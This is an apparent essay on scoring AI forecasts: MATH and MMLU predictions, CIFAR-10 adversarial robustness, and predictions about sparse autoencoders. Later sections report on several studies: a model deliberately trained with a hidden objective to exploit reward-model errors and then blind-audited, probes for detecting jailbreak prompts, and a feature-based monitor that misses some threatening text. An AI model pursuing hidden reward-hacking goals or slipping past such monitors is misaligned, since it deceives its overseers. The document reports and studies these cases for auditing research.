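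A reader replied that the text of the Metaculus question did not exclude code. Another argued that the ban was arbitrary, since a model could in principle contain a calculator. The creator answered that exams ban particular tools, not mental arithmetic.

The ban makes sense for a test of problem-solving, but forecasters shouldn't have to find a rule in a comment thread. Even Steinhardt, who was to decide unclear cases, seems to have missed it. In July 2022 he listed calculators among the ways to raise the score and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one within a year, assuming at least one company published a paper on mathematics.

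### Recording the reasons

Steinhardt made that estimate while preparing his own forecast for June 2023. He spent an hour on it with his research group and published the reasoning along with the numbers.

One approach was to extend the trend. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would take them from 50.3% to 85.1% in a year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he guessed that MATH progress would slow to 60% of its earlier pace, which gave a forecast of 71%.

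He also estimated the chance of no progress. Since the start of 2019, researchers had published six papers that set broad new records for language models, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for papers aimed at mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. He put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%, allowing for a correlation between the two kinds of paper and for the possibility that new models would not be tested on MATH. Finally, he moved his forecast towards the Metaculus median, which was 74%.

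The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. GPT-4's MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU, though they had a month longer to make their forecasts.

The forecasters could have seen from simple arithmetic that their MMLU forecast was too low. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. The record of 67.5% belonged to a model called Chinchilla, but Minerva beat Chinchilla by 20.1 points on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects out of 57. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would add 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. Steinhardt pointed this out before the result was known.

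After the deadline, he graded his reasoning as well as his numbers. He had expected a larger model to add about 6 points on MATH, which seemed about right. He attributed roughly 8 more points to a training step that Lightman and colleagues had meant only to tidy the format of the model's solutions. He had forgotten that new models would train on more data. He had also overlooked that a new record-holder could be worse in some respects. This one had received much less extra mathematical training than Minerva. His verdict was "good but not great". His breakdown of the gains is partly guesswork, because OpenAI hadn't published how it trained GPT-4.

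### A tournament and a survey

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and subject experts, and included a question about MATH scores in 2024. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts had given a 21.4% chance to the actual result on MATH and 25% to the actual result on MMLU, another benchmark, while the superforecasters had given 9.3% and 7.2%.

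In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, less than five points above Minerva's recent score. They had failed to anticipate Minerva, and Steinhardt notes that the experts may have looked better only because they heard about it in time.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.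 Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking how well different kinds of forecasters do on questions that resolve soon. This should help identify better forecasting methods, but it may not settle arguments about the distant future, because forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions in the tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

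In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most research benchmarks but much too low on Cybench. Some respondents had assumed the test would remain hard and had not extrapolated from its past trend. Others expected companies to hide high scores that might attract scrutiny. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score, so they probably hadn't checked the scale.

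Timing may explain part of the survey's success. While the survey was open, and within a month of FrontierMath's release, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on the benchmark from 2% to about 25%, a jump like Minerva's on MATH. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterward.

The respondents also expected unusually fast progress in AI. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but this half was no more accurate on the research benchmarks than those who expected it later.

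Forecasts of AI capabilities can still be too low. *Hurtling through 2026* includes a mid-January forecast of the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time. By early March, that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

### MATH today

MATH is now close to solved. Barnett (2021) asked on Metaculus what the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset would be by 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. The final community forecast was 95%, though by then forecasters could see almost all the evidence. The Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast of 52% for June 2025 was more than 40 points too low.

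Even a question this simple may not be resolved on time. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) covered the Hypermind contest's remaining dates. It closed in June 2025 and was due to resolve that August, but was still unresolved in October.

Attention has moved from MATH to FrontierMath and to mathematical research itself. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 included an acknowledgment of AI use, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the August preprints, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

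### Which lessons carry over to safety

When researchers have tried few methods on a problem, forecasters should leave room for a large jump. The researcher Owain Evans argued after the first results that forecasters in 2021 should have given more than a 5% chance to a MATH score of 80%, though he admitted this was hindsight. There were precedents, such as LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, on which scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland found his ranges for numerical questions were too narrow on average, while his most confident yes-or-no forecasts had held up. He suggests mixing a very wide distribution into the main forecast with a small weight.

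Leaving some probability for a large surprise worsens a forecast's score only slightly if the surprise doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had used a bell curve centred on 13% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The log score for a numerical forecast is the negative natural log of the probability density at the result, so lower is better. A result of 50.3% would score 45.8. If the forecaster had kept 80% of the probability in the bell curve and spread the other 20% evenly between 13% and 90%, the score would be 6.0. If the result had been exactly 13%, the wider forecast would have scored only about 0.2 worse than the bell curve alone.

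The same reasoning applies to a new safety benchmark that few people have worked on, but the forecaster should also put more probability on no progress. MATH scores improved because Google applied one of its largest models to the benchmark, and a safety problem may have no such sponsor. If serious papers on a problem appear once every two years instead of 1.7 times a year, the chance of a year with none rises from 18% to 61%. A sensible forecast could then put more than half its probability on the current score and still give 10% to a very large gain. For a problem that many groups have studied for a decade, such as adversarial robustness, there is less reason to expect a large jump from an easy idea.

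An attacker who adapts can later show that a defence never worked, as Nasr and colleagues did for most of the 12 language-model defences they retested. MATH forecasters didn't face this risk, because a later model couldn't lower Minerva's score. A forecast of the best robust accuracy should therefore give some probability to a result below today's published record, unless the question specifies a fixed attack.

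Exact rules matter even more for safety forecasts than for MATH. Allowing 64 attempts raised Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3%, but giving an attacker 64 attempts would make a defence look worse. The MATH problems also had agreed answers, while in a test of deception detection the judge may first have to decide whether the model was deceiving anyone. The judge should also be someone other than the forecaster. Steinhardt filled both roles for the 2023 MATH question and admitted that this was "perhaps a bit sketchy", though he expected most cases to be clear.

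Asking when a score will first pass a threshold works less well for safety than it did for MATH. A robustness score might not pass its threshold for decades, and nobody could grade the forecast in the meantime. It would be better to also ask for the score on several fixed dates.

Recording reasons is probably the most useful habit to copy, because safety forecasters will have few results to learn from. Someone predicting progress on interpretability could list the improvements they expect, with a probability and a likely size for each, and learn something about every item from a single result. Finding out what caused a gain may be easier than it was for GPT-4 if the researchers publish their methods and test the effect of removing each part. An outsider should do the grading, since forecasters may be generous about their own reasons.

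The evidence that practice helps is weaker. Steinhardt did much better in his second year, but on only two questions, and by then MATH scores had less room to rise. Prieto found that an earlier set of Metaculus forecasts, by a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged a log score of 1.77 on numerical questions, compared with 0.70 in the later tournament (higher is better on Metaculus's version). The questions were different, so the forecasters' skill may not explain the whole difference.

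Practice on capability benchmarks could even make safety forecasts worse. Someone who learned from MATH to expect faster progress everywhere would have done badly on the contest's robustness question and the tournament's climate questions. A safer habit is to check what existing methods can already do, as Steinhardt did for MMLU. Forecasters could get practice closer to safety by predicting whether each newly published defence will survive six months of adaptive attacks, which would give them results twice a year.

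## The forecast of adversarial robustness that fell short

The Hypermind contest's robustness question was about CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. In August 2021 the crowd predicted that the best robust accuracy would be 70.4% on 30 June 2022, but it was 66.6%. The contest's other three benchmarks all met or exceeded their forecasts, and people have since cited the robustness shortfall as evidence that AI safety is progressing more slowly than AI capabilities.

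### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Each CIFAR-10 photograph belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. A classifier trained in the ordinary way labels about 95% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly, but it labels none of them correctly if an attacker can alter them slightly.

The usual limit on the attacker is 8/255. Computers store each pixel as three brightness values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the scale. The attacker may change every value in the photograph and knows everything about the model. If x is the photograph with its values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, y is the correct label, f is the model and δ is the list of changes, the model withstands attack on that photograph when:

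f(x + δ) = y for every δ in which no entry is larger than 8/255 in either direction

Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs for which this holds. Nobody can try every possible δ, so researchers search for one that makes the model fail. The most popular search, projected gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each brightness value would increase the model's error. It moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. If the search finds nothing, researchers count the model as robust on that photograph, although a better search might have succeeded. A published score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

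Many early defences got high scores only because the attacks on them were weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain one way this happens. If a model is extremely confident in its answers, the error signal that guides the attack's search rounds to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. When they divided one such model's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change any of its answers, the same attack worked far better.

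Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Each attack is tried on the photographs on which the earlier ones failed, and one of the four uses only the model's outputs. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so researchers can't weaken the test of their own defence by choosing bad ones. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

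Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, around this test. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves and exclude types of defence that tend to confuse attacks without stopping them, such as classifiers that add randomness to their answers. They also invite outsiders to try other attacks on the listed models. If anyone gets a model's score below its AutoAttack result, the leaderboard shows both scores and ranks the model by the lower one. Four published defences on the list score under 2%.

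### The forecast and the result

When the crowd made its forecasts, the record was 66.56%, set in March 2021 by *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). It was still the record on 30 June 2022, so a forecast of "no change" would have been exactly right. The crowd had expected a rise of 3.8 points in about ten months.

Expecting some progress was reasonable, because the record had risen by about 7 points a year since the leaderboard's oldest entry, which is from 2018 and scores 44.04%. Extrapolating that pace from August 2021 would have given a forecast of about 73% for June 2022, which was worse than the crowd's. There were also signs of a slowdown. The March 2021 record was only 0.7 points higher than the previous record, from October 2020, and Rebuffi and colleagues noted that gains from new training techniques had slowed dramatically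 over the preceding two years.

The robustness forecast missed by 3.8 points, much less than the forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt judged that the result was somewhat in the tail of the forecast, where the probability was still non-negligible. It was inside the 90% range, so if the forecast was roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation was at least 2.3 points (3.8/1.645).

Even so, 3.8 points is too much to attribute to measurement noise. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same network ten times, its robust accuracy varied by only about 0.4 points.

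The ruling depended on which attacks counted. A defence presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2021 scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, so a judge using AutoAttack alone could have ruled that robustness had progressed faster than forecast. The defence was a modified version of Rebuffi and colleagues' network. When testers altered photographs to fool the original network and showed them to the modified one, its score dropped to 64.20%, lower than the original's.

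### The record since then

| Date | Best robust accuracy | What had raised it since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 66.56% | (forecasts made) |
| 30 June 2022 | 66.56% | No gain |
| 30 June 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million images from a better image generator |
| 30 June 2024 | 73.71% | More computing power, better divided between model and data |
| 30 June 2025 | 73.71% | No gain |
| April 2026 | 73.71% | No gain |

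These values come from RobustBench and the publication dates of its entries. The paper reporting 70.69% appeared at a conference in July 2023 but had been public as a preprint since February. The record therefore reached the level the crowd had forecast for June 2022 between seven and eight months late.

Steinhardt's 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, scored only MATH and MMLU, but the crowd's robustness forecasts for June 2023, 2024 and 2025 were probably too high as well. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 record was only 0.3 points above the crowd's forecast for June 2022, and the records for June 2024 and June 2025 were both 3.3 points above it. The crowd probably expected larger gains than these by each date, since it had expected 3.8 points in the first ten months alone.

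Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the current record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks their model first. One later defence scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

Most of the gains have come from extra training images. In adversarial training, defenders alter the training photographs to fool the model and teach it to label the altered versions correctly. After a while the model keeps improving on the photographs it has seen but gets worse on new ones. Extra images prevent this. The October 2020 team reached 57.14% with CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs and 65.87% with outside photographs added. Rebuffi and colleagues added half a million outside photographs and pasted pieces of images onto one another. They also showed that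 artificial images could partly replace the outside ones, reaching 64.20% without outside data.

Later teams used far more artificial images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million and just missed the record, with 66.10%. The 2023 record was set with half as many images from a better generator, so some of the progress on this safety measure came from better image generation, which is a capability.

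Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and computing power could go. They trained models of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula for the model's loss, a measure of its error. For artificial images as good as real ones, the formula is:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The A term shrinks as the model grows and the B term shrinks as the data grows, but E remains however large either gets. The fit showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. A network with less than a third of the parameters beat it by about a percentage point with the same training compute, and using more compute produced the 73.71%.

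The same formula implies that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%. Getting there with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Training one of the paper's best models had taken a little over 10²¹ operations. This is one of the few estimates of how much more effort of a particular kind would help with a safety problem. It implies that more computing power alone would help very little, though better algorithms could change the estimate.

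The ceiling seems to come partly from the test. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered photographs that fooled their best model. Assuming they would get all the others right, they would average about 90% on the full set. In some of the photographs, the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 photographs as invalid for such reasons. Without them, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Three people from the research team are a very small sample, but forecasters should allow for the possibility that robust accuracy will never reach 95% under the present rules, even if someone builds a classifier as robust as a person.

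### Does safety lag behind capabilities?

Steinhardt called the 2022 result "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that capabilities were progressing quickly and safety properties slowly. To get from the contest's scores to that conclusion, one has to accept all of the following:

- Robustness progressed less than forecast, and the three capability benchmarks progressed more.
- The forecasts were equally demanding, so beating or missing them shows which field was faster.
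- The pattern was not luck.
- Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a fair stand-in for safety.

The scores are reliable if adapted attacks count. They are less clear as evidence about the speed of progress, because progress can fall short of a forecast without being slow. If the crowd had forecast 60% on MATH and 66% on robustness, the same results would have supported the opposite conclusion.

Comparing progress directly, without the forecasts, would be fairer with benchmarks of similar age. Between August 2021 and June 2022, the MATH record rose by 43 points and the robustness record did not rise. But MATH was a new benchmark on which researchers had tried few methods, while the robustness leaderboard already covered more than 40 models published by the end of 2020. The robustness record had also risen quickly early on, from 44% in 2018 to almost 60% by the end of 2019.

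Luck is hard to rule out with one safety benchmark and one scored date. If exactly one of the four benchmarks fell short at random, it would be the robustness one a quarter of the time. MATH would also have fallen short if its deadline had been a week earlier. The evidence is weaker still because the forecast was wide, and a calibrated forecaster should expect results this far from the middle fairly often. Hypermind's limit on how much uncertainty forecasters could express may have made the result look more surprising than it was.

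Suppose robustness had a 70% chance of falling short of its forecast if safety lags, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Someone who was 50% confident that safety lags should then become about 58% confident. These probabilities are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would justify a large change of mind.

CIFAR-10 represents some safety problems better than others. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and real attackers don't have to keep their changes within 8/255. The benchmark also has little to do with whether a language model deceives its users, but it does include an opponent who searches for weaknesses, which is what makes jailbreaks hard to stop. Bartoldson and colleagues find it concerning that nobody has a strong defence even for such a simple set of photographs, because large general-purpose models may be even harder to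 protect. This seems to me a reason for pessimism about jailbreaks, though not about interpretability.

People who cite the result often want to conclude that safety is the harder problem. To support that, they would need to know how much work went into each benchmark, and the contest's questions did not specify a level of effort. Many teams were working on robustness. The leaderboard lists 17 models dated 2022, none of which beat the record from March 2021. But they worked on a small scale. Minerva, which set the MATH record, had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the network that held the robustness record. Companies also had a commercial reason to improve at mathematics, but less reason to pursue robust classifiers, which still do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs.

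Even less is known about how much effort researchers have made during the standstill since 2024. Going by the dates on the leaderboard, the number of new models fell from 25 in 2020 to 4 in 2023, then rose to 10 in 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), which drew on the leaderboard in July 2026, also found no model on it from after 2024. The record would look equally flat whether researchers had run out of ideas, moved on to language models or stopped submitting their results.

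People have nevertheless continued to cite the result in debates about AI risk. An essay on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited it in a footnote as "an isolated, but illustrative, data point" for the view that safety research isn't keeping pace. In a later online discussion, a participant named Rob mentioned predictions about safety, and another, who hadn't heard of any, asked for a link. A third guessed that Rob meant the footnote, followed its link to a tweet by Steinhardt and from there to the contest results, and said they had no other predictions to offer. Rob confirmed that he had meant the contest. The footnote, the tweet and the discussion all rest on the same 3.8-point shortfall, though someone who came across them separately might count them as three pieces of evidence.

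## Scored predictions about sparse autoencoders

Interpretability has a slightly longer record of scored forecasts than robustness, mostly because of Stephen Casper. In 2024 he published two sets of predictions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal activity into features researchers hope to interpret. Other people opened prediction markets on similar questions.

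### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out on 21 May, and he graded it that day in *EIS XIII*.

| The paper would include | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People looking at what activates features and judging whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down to see the effect | 95% | Yes |
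| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Retraining a model through its SAE features, and beating standard methods | 20% | No |
| Using an SAE to strip out abilities that its training data didn't exercise | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new flaw that the SAE's training data didn't contain | 5% | No |
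| Using an SAE to flag unusual inputs without having seen examples | 15% | No |
| Training a model to behave well while an attacker disturbs its features | 10% | No |
| Editing arbitrary behaviours, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper graded the paper by its surplus, the sum of the outcomes minus the probabilities. His probabilities sum to 3.74 and three of the events happened, so the paper scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. His own Brier score was about 0.022, which is excellent.

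The two scores differ so much because they weight small errors differently. A 20% forecast for an event that doesn't happen adds 0.04 to the squared error but takes 0.20 off the paper's score. The seven events that didn't happen lowered the paper's score by 1.00 in total, and the three that happened raised it by 0.26.

A score of −0.74 is weak evidence that the paper underperformed. If the events are independent, the standard deviation of the surplus is √1.04, or about 1.02, so −0.74 is only about 0.7 standard deviations below zero. By Casper's numbers, there was a 33% chance that none of the seven unlikely events would happen. The exact pattern in the table had a 25% chance, more than any other pattern.

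The set could hardly have produced strong evidence of underperformance. As long as the three likely events happened, the score couldn't fall below −0.74. If three of the seven unlikely events had also happened, it would have risen to +2.26, more than two standard deviations above zero. A set meant to detect underperformance needs more predictions with probabilities near 50%.

Casper's Brier score also needs some discounting. In the original post, which Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* quotes at length, he explained that he expected the first three events because earlier interpretability papers had already done such things. He also judged the outcomes himself, ruling that Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features counted as a demonstration but "definitely" not as competitively finding and removing a harmful behaviour. A judge who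 accepted both would have given the paper +0.26 and Casper a Brier score of 0.072. He mentioned having been wrong about interpretability before, so these ten predictions aren't his whole record.

A larger problem for judging tractability is that each probability combines the chance that Anthropic would try something with the chance that it would work. Casper thought the company was interested in training against disturbed features but wasn't working on it, and he doubted that it would attempt arbitrary edits at all. A 20% forecast could mean a 25% chance of an attempt and an 80% chance of success if it tried, or the reverse, and a reader can't tell which from a NO. If the predictions had been conditional on Anthropic making a serious attempt, a judge would have had to void every prediction for which it made none.

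### What readers made of the score

Casper thought that the paper had brilliant experiments but relied on demos on easy cases and cherry-picked examples, and didn't show that SAEs could compete with other tools. He was starting to suspect that "safety washing", presenting research as safety work to improve a reputation, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety did. He objected to broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He also objected that the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a feature seems to have a clear meaning but doesn't.

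The score can't support a suspicion about motives. Some readers thought the criticism went too far. One pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had openly said how much remained to be done. Another argued that it was important to learn whether SAEs work on large models, and that outsiders couldn't test this themselves, though they could run some of the other missing experiments. But a third reader defended Casper, saying he hadn't called the paper worthless, only worse than expected. The reader compared the paper to a profitable company whose share price falls because investors had expected more.

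Others supplied better evidence for Casper's view than the −0.74. One reader noted that the paper adjusted a feature for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but never checked whether this changed the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark. The same reader found that some text closely related to AI threatening humanity barely activated the feature for that subject. A monitor that raised an alarm only when the feature was strongly active would miss such text.

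When a reader asked why the paper's feature adjustments didn't count as a practical task, Casper replied that Anthropic should have chosen a list of edits in advance and compared the SAE with other editing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE needs a lot of computing power before the first edit.

### The follow-up market

A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, asked whether at least eight of the ten things would happen publicly by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three already had, so the market would resolve YES if at least five of the remaining seven did. The market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, stood at 16% at one point before it closed. If the seven were independent and equally likely, 16% would imply about a 45% chance for each. Casper had given none of them more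 than 25%, though his numbers were for a single paper and the market counted anyone's work over a year.

The market resolved NO on 2 June 2025. According to Manifold, the market's creator wrote that they presumed the eight hadn't happened and gave people a short time to argue otherwise. That seems reasonable for a question with 18 traders, but it isn't a check of each item. The threshold also discards most of the information. The market would have resolved NO whether researchers had achieved none of the seven or four of them, which would have been remarkable progress. Seven separate questions would have been much more useful.

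### Eight predictions without a date

In October 2024, Casper published eight new predictions for the next SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He applied the same probabilities to all three companies because he didn't know enough about their plans to distinguish them. He also counted papers on other dictionary learning methods, which also break a model's activity into many simpler parts.

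| What the SAE would do | What it had to compete with | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that its training data contained | Ordinary retraining and unlearning | 60% |
| Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | Standard adversarial attacks | 20% |
| Detect unusual inputs | Statistical anomaly detectors | 20% |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that its training data convincingly lacked | Ordinary retraining and unlearning | 15% |
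| Retrain the model through small changes to its features | Other cheap retraining methods | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | Retraining and model editing | 15% |
| Attack the model through its features, or train it against such attacks | Other methods that act on internal activity | 10% |
| Protect the model from harmful behaviours that its training data lacked | Compression methods | 10% |

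Although Casper thought the May paper had underdelivered, he had become more optimistic about four of these tasks. His probability for fixing a behaviour that the training data contained rose from 25% to 60%, and for arbitrary edits from 5% to 15%. He had become less optimistic about others. His probability for retraining a model through its features fell from 20% to 15%, even though in October an SAE only had to be competitive with other retraining methods, whereas in May it had to beat them.

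Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion. If his team got a good result on any of the eight, it would probably publish that result alone instead of waiting for more. It might also publish negative results, or work unrelated to practical tasks. He therefore thought the probabilities, which sum to 165%, should sum to well under 100%, at least for a DeepMind paper. He recommended predicting what would happen by a specific date.

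Casper's probabilities can sum to more than 100% because one paper could do several of these things. The sum is the number of items he expected the paper to achieve, however the items are correlated. If papers never achieve more than one, though, the sum can't exceed 100%. Casper, who posts on LessWrong as scasper, replied that 1.65 items per paper matched his expectations. He conceded that Shah had a point and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did one thing really well. Under his formula, such a paper would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, almost as low as the score of the paper that had disappointed him.

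Another reader defended Casper by assuming he meant the next *big* paper, but still wanted a date, because a forecast about the next big advance predicts little if the advance can come at any time. It soon became unclear what counted as a paper, too. In March 2025, DeepMind's team published its SAE results as a post of research "snippets" that it didn't consider a good fit for a paper. The post did none of the eight things, so it scores −1.65 if it counts as a paper; otherwise, the DeepMind forecast stayed open.

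It is unclear whether Casper ever graded all eight. In a reply on his later post, *EIS XV: A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*, he explained that he was assuming researchers could use the SAE features they had found to steer the model, and that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge. This sounds like a defence of crediting a team with "finding and fixing" a behaviour it had only found. If that item was a YES and the other seven were NO, the paper would score −0.65 and Casper's Brier score would be 0.041. If all eight were NO, the figures would be −1.65 and 0.066.

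### Nanda's market and the contest with baselines

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, had opened a broader question in 2024. Casper described it as a Metaculus market on whether researchers would, within a year, successfully use SAEs or another dictionary learning method on a downstream task and beat baselines. A downstream task is one that people care about for reasons other than interpretability. The market stood at 63% in October 2024. Casper found that surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher number.

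His other forecasts fit that view. If each of three companies had a 60% chance of fixing a harmful behaviour competitively, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 94%. That chance would fall towards 60% if the companies tended to succeed or fail together, but including other researchers and other tasks would raise it again.

The market's exact wording and resolution are hard to trace, but the following year's research shows the evidence a judge would have had to weigh.

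Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Shah and Nanda, reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to be useful for ambitious goals. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a language model, a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. The test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts and used unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts included harmful text, for example to ask for synonyms of its key words. An ordinary probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few readable SAE features would avoid this and do better on new kinds of prompt.

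The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, and it also handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity than on the activity itself, which suggests that the SAE discarded relevant information.

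SAEs did help in one way, by quickly revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison, and acknowledged that this may have helped the ordinary probes. The team still decided to give SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. Smith and colleagues said their own result alone wouldn't have justified this decision, but other groups had also reported failures in probing, unlearning and steering.

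Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets. Adding them to a toolkit of other methods was a better test, and the team couldn't find a combination that consistently improved the toolkit.

An earlier version of that work looked like a success. Kantamneni and Engels first titled their post with a question about what SAE probing is good for and the answer "Absolutely something!" They later updated it to say that the results were "substantially more negative". Ordinary probes had turned out to work just as well on the case studies that had excited them most, and a better ordinary probe removed most of the advantage that SAEs seemed to have on longer passages of text. A judge who settled a forecast on the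 first version would have ruled YES. Beating a baseline is weak evidence until someone has tried hard to improve the baseline, just as some defences hold only until someone designs an attack for them.

Nanda's market could still have resolved YES on a narrow success. Smith and colleagues knew of a few cases in which SAEs did well in a clear comparison, including one that involved recognising regular expressions (the patterns programmers use to search text), but they considered most of these cases niche or contrived. Casper had praised the market's rules for describing a game-changing advance, and by March 2025 Nanda's own team thought SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon. NO is therefore the more natural ruling, unless niche tasks counted under the rules. The 63% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.40 after a NO and 0.14 after a YES.

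### The auditing game

The best result for SAEs in 2025 came from a blind audit, apparently the one Amodei described in his essay. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret goal. They first taught it about errors in reward models, the automated graders that companies use to train language models, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also did other things it had learned that reward models would score highly, even though its training had never rewarded them. This showed that it had acquired a general goal, not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

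Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three of them found the hidden objective, using SAEs among other techniques. A forecast that most teams would succeed in a blind audit would have resolved YES.

A forecast that SAEs would beat the best simple method would have fared worse. In a discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks said that semantic search, which searches the training data for passages with a given meaning, was a good baseline in the game. A team that can search the training data for the cause of a flaw may not need to look inside the model. This doesn't show how well SAEs would do when investigators lack access to the training data, as outside auditors often do.

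In an open replication of the experiment, Anthropic planted the same kind of objective in a Llama model and found that simple methods using only the model's replies failed to uncover it. An SAE feature related to reinforcement learning did activate when the model exploited the graders' errors. This is only a hint that SAEs help, because nobody ran a blind audit. The researchers already knew the objective, which makes a relevant feature much easier to recognise, and they said they didn't know whether finding it would have led a team to the answer.

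Commenting on the study by Marks and colleagues, Nanda called auditing games one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are. Sheshadri and colleagues later extended the approach to 56 models and found that SAEs gave their auditing agent little benefit overall.

### Known and unknown concepts

By 2026, researchers had described more specifically what SAEs are good for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says they are pretty great for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler tools such as linear probes work better. In *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues make the same distinction and argue that it reconciles the method's failures with its successes.

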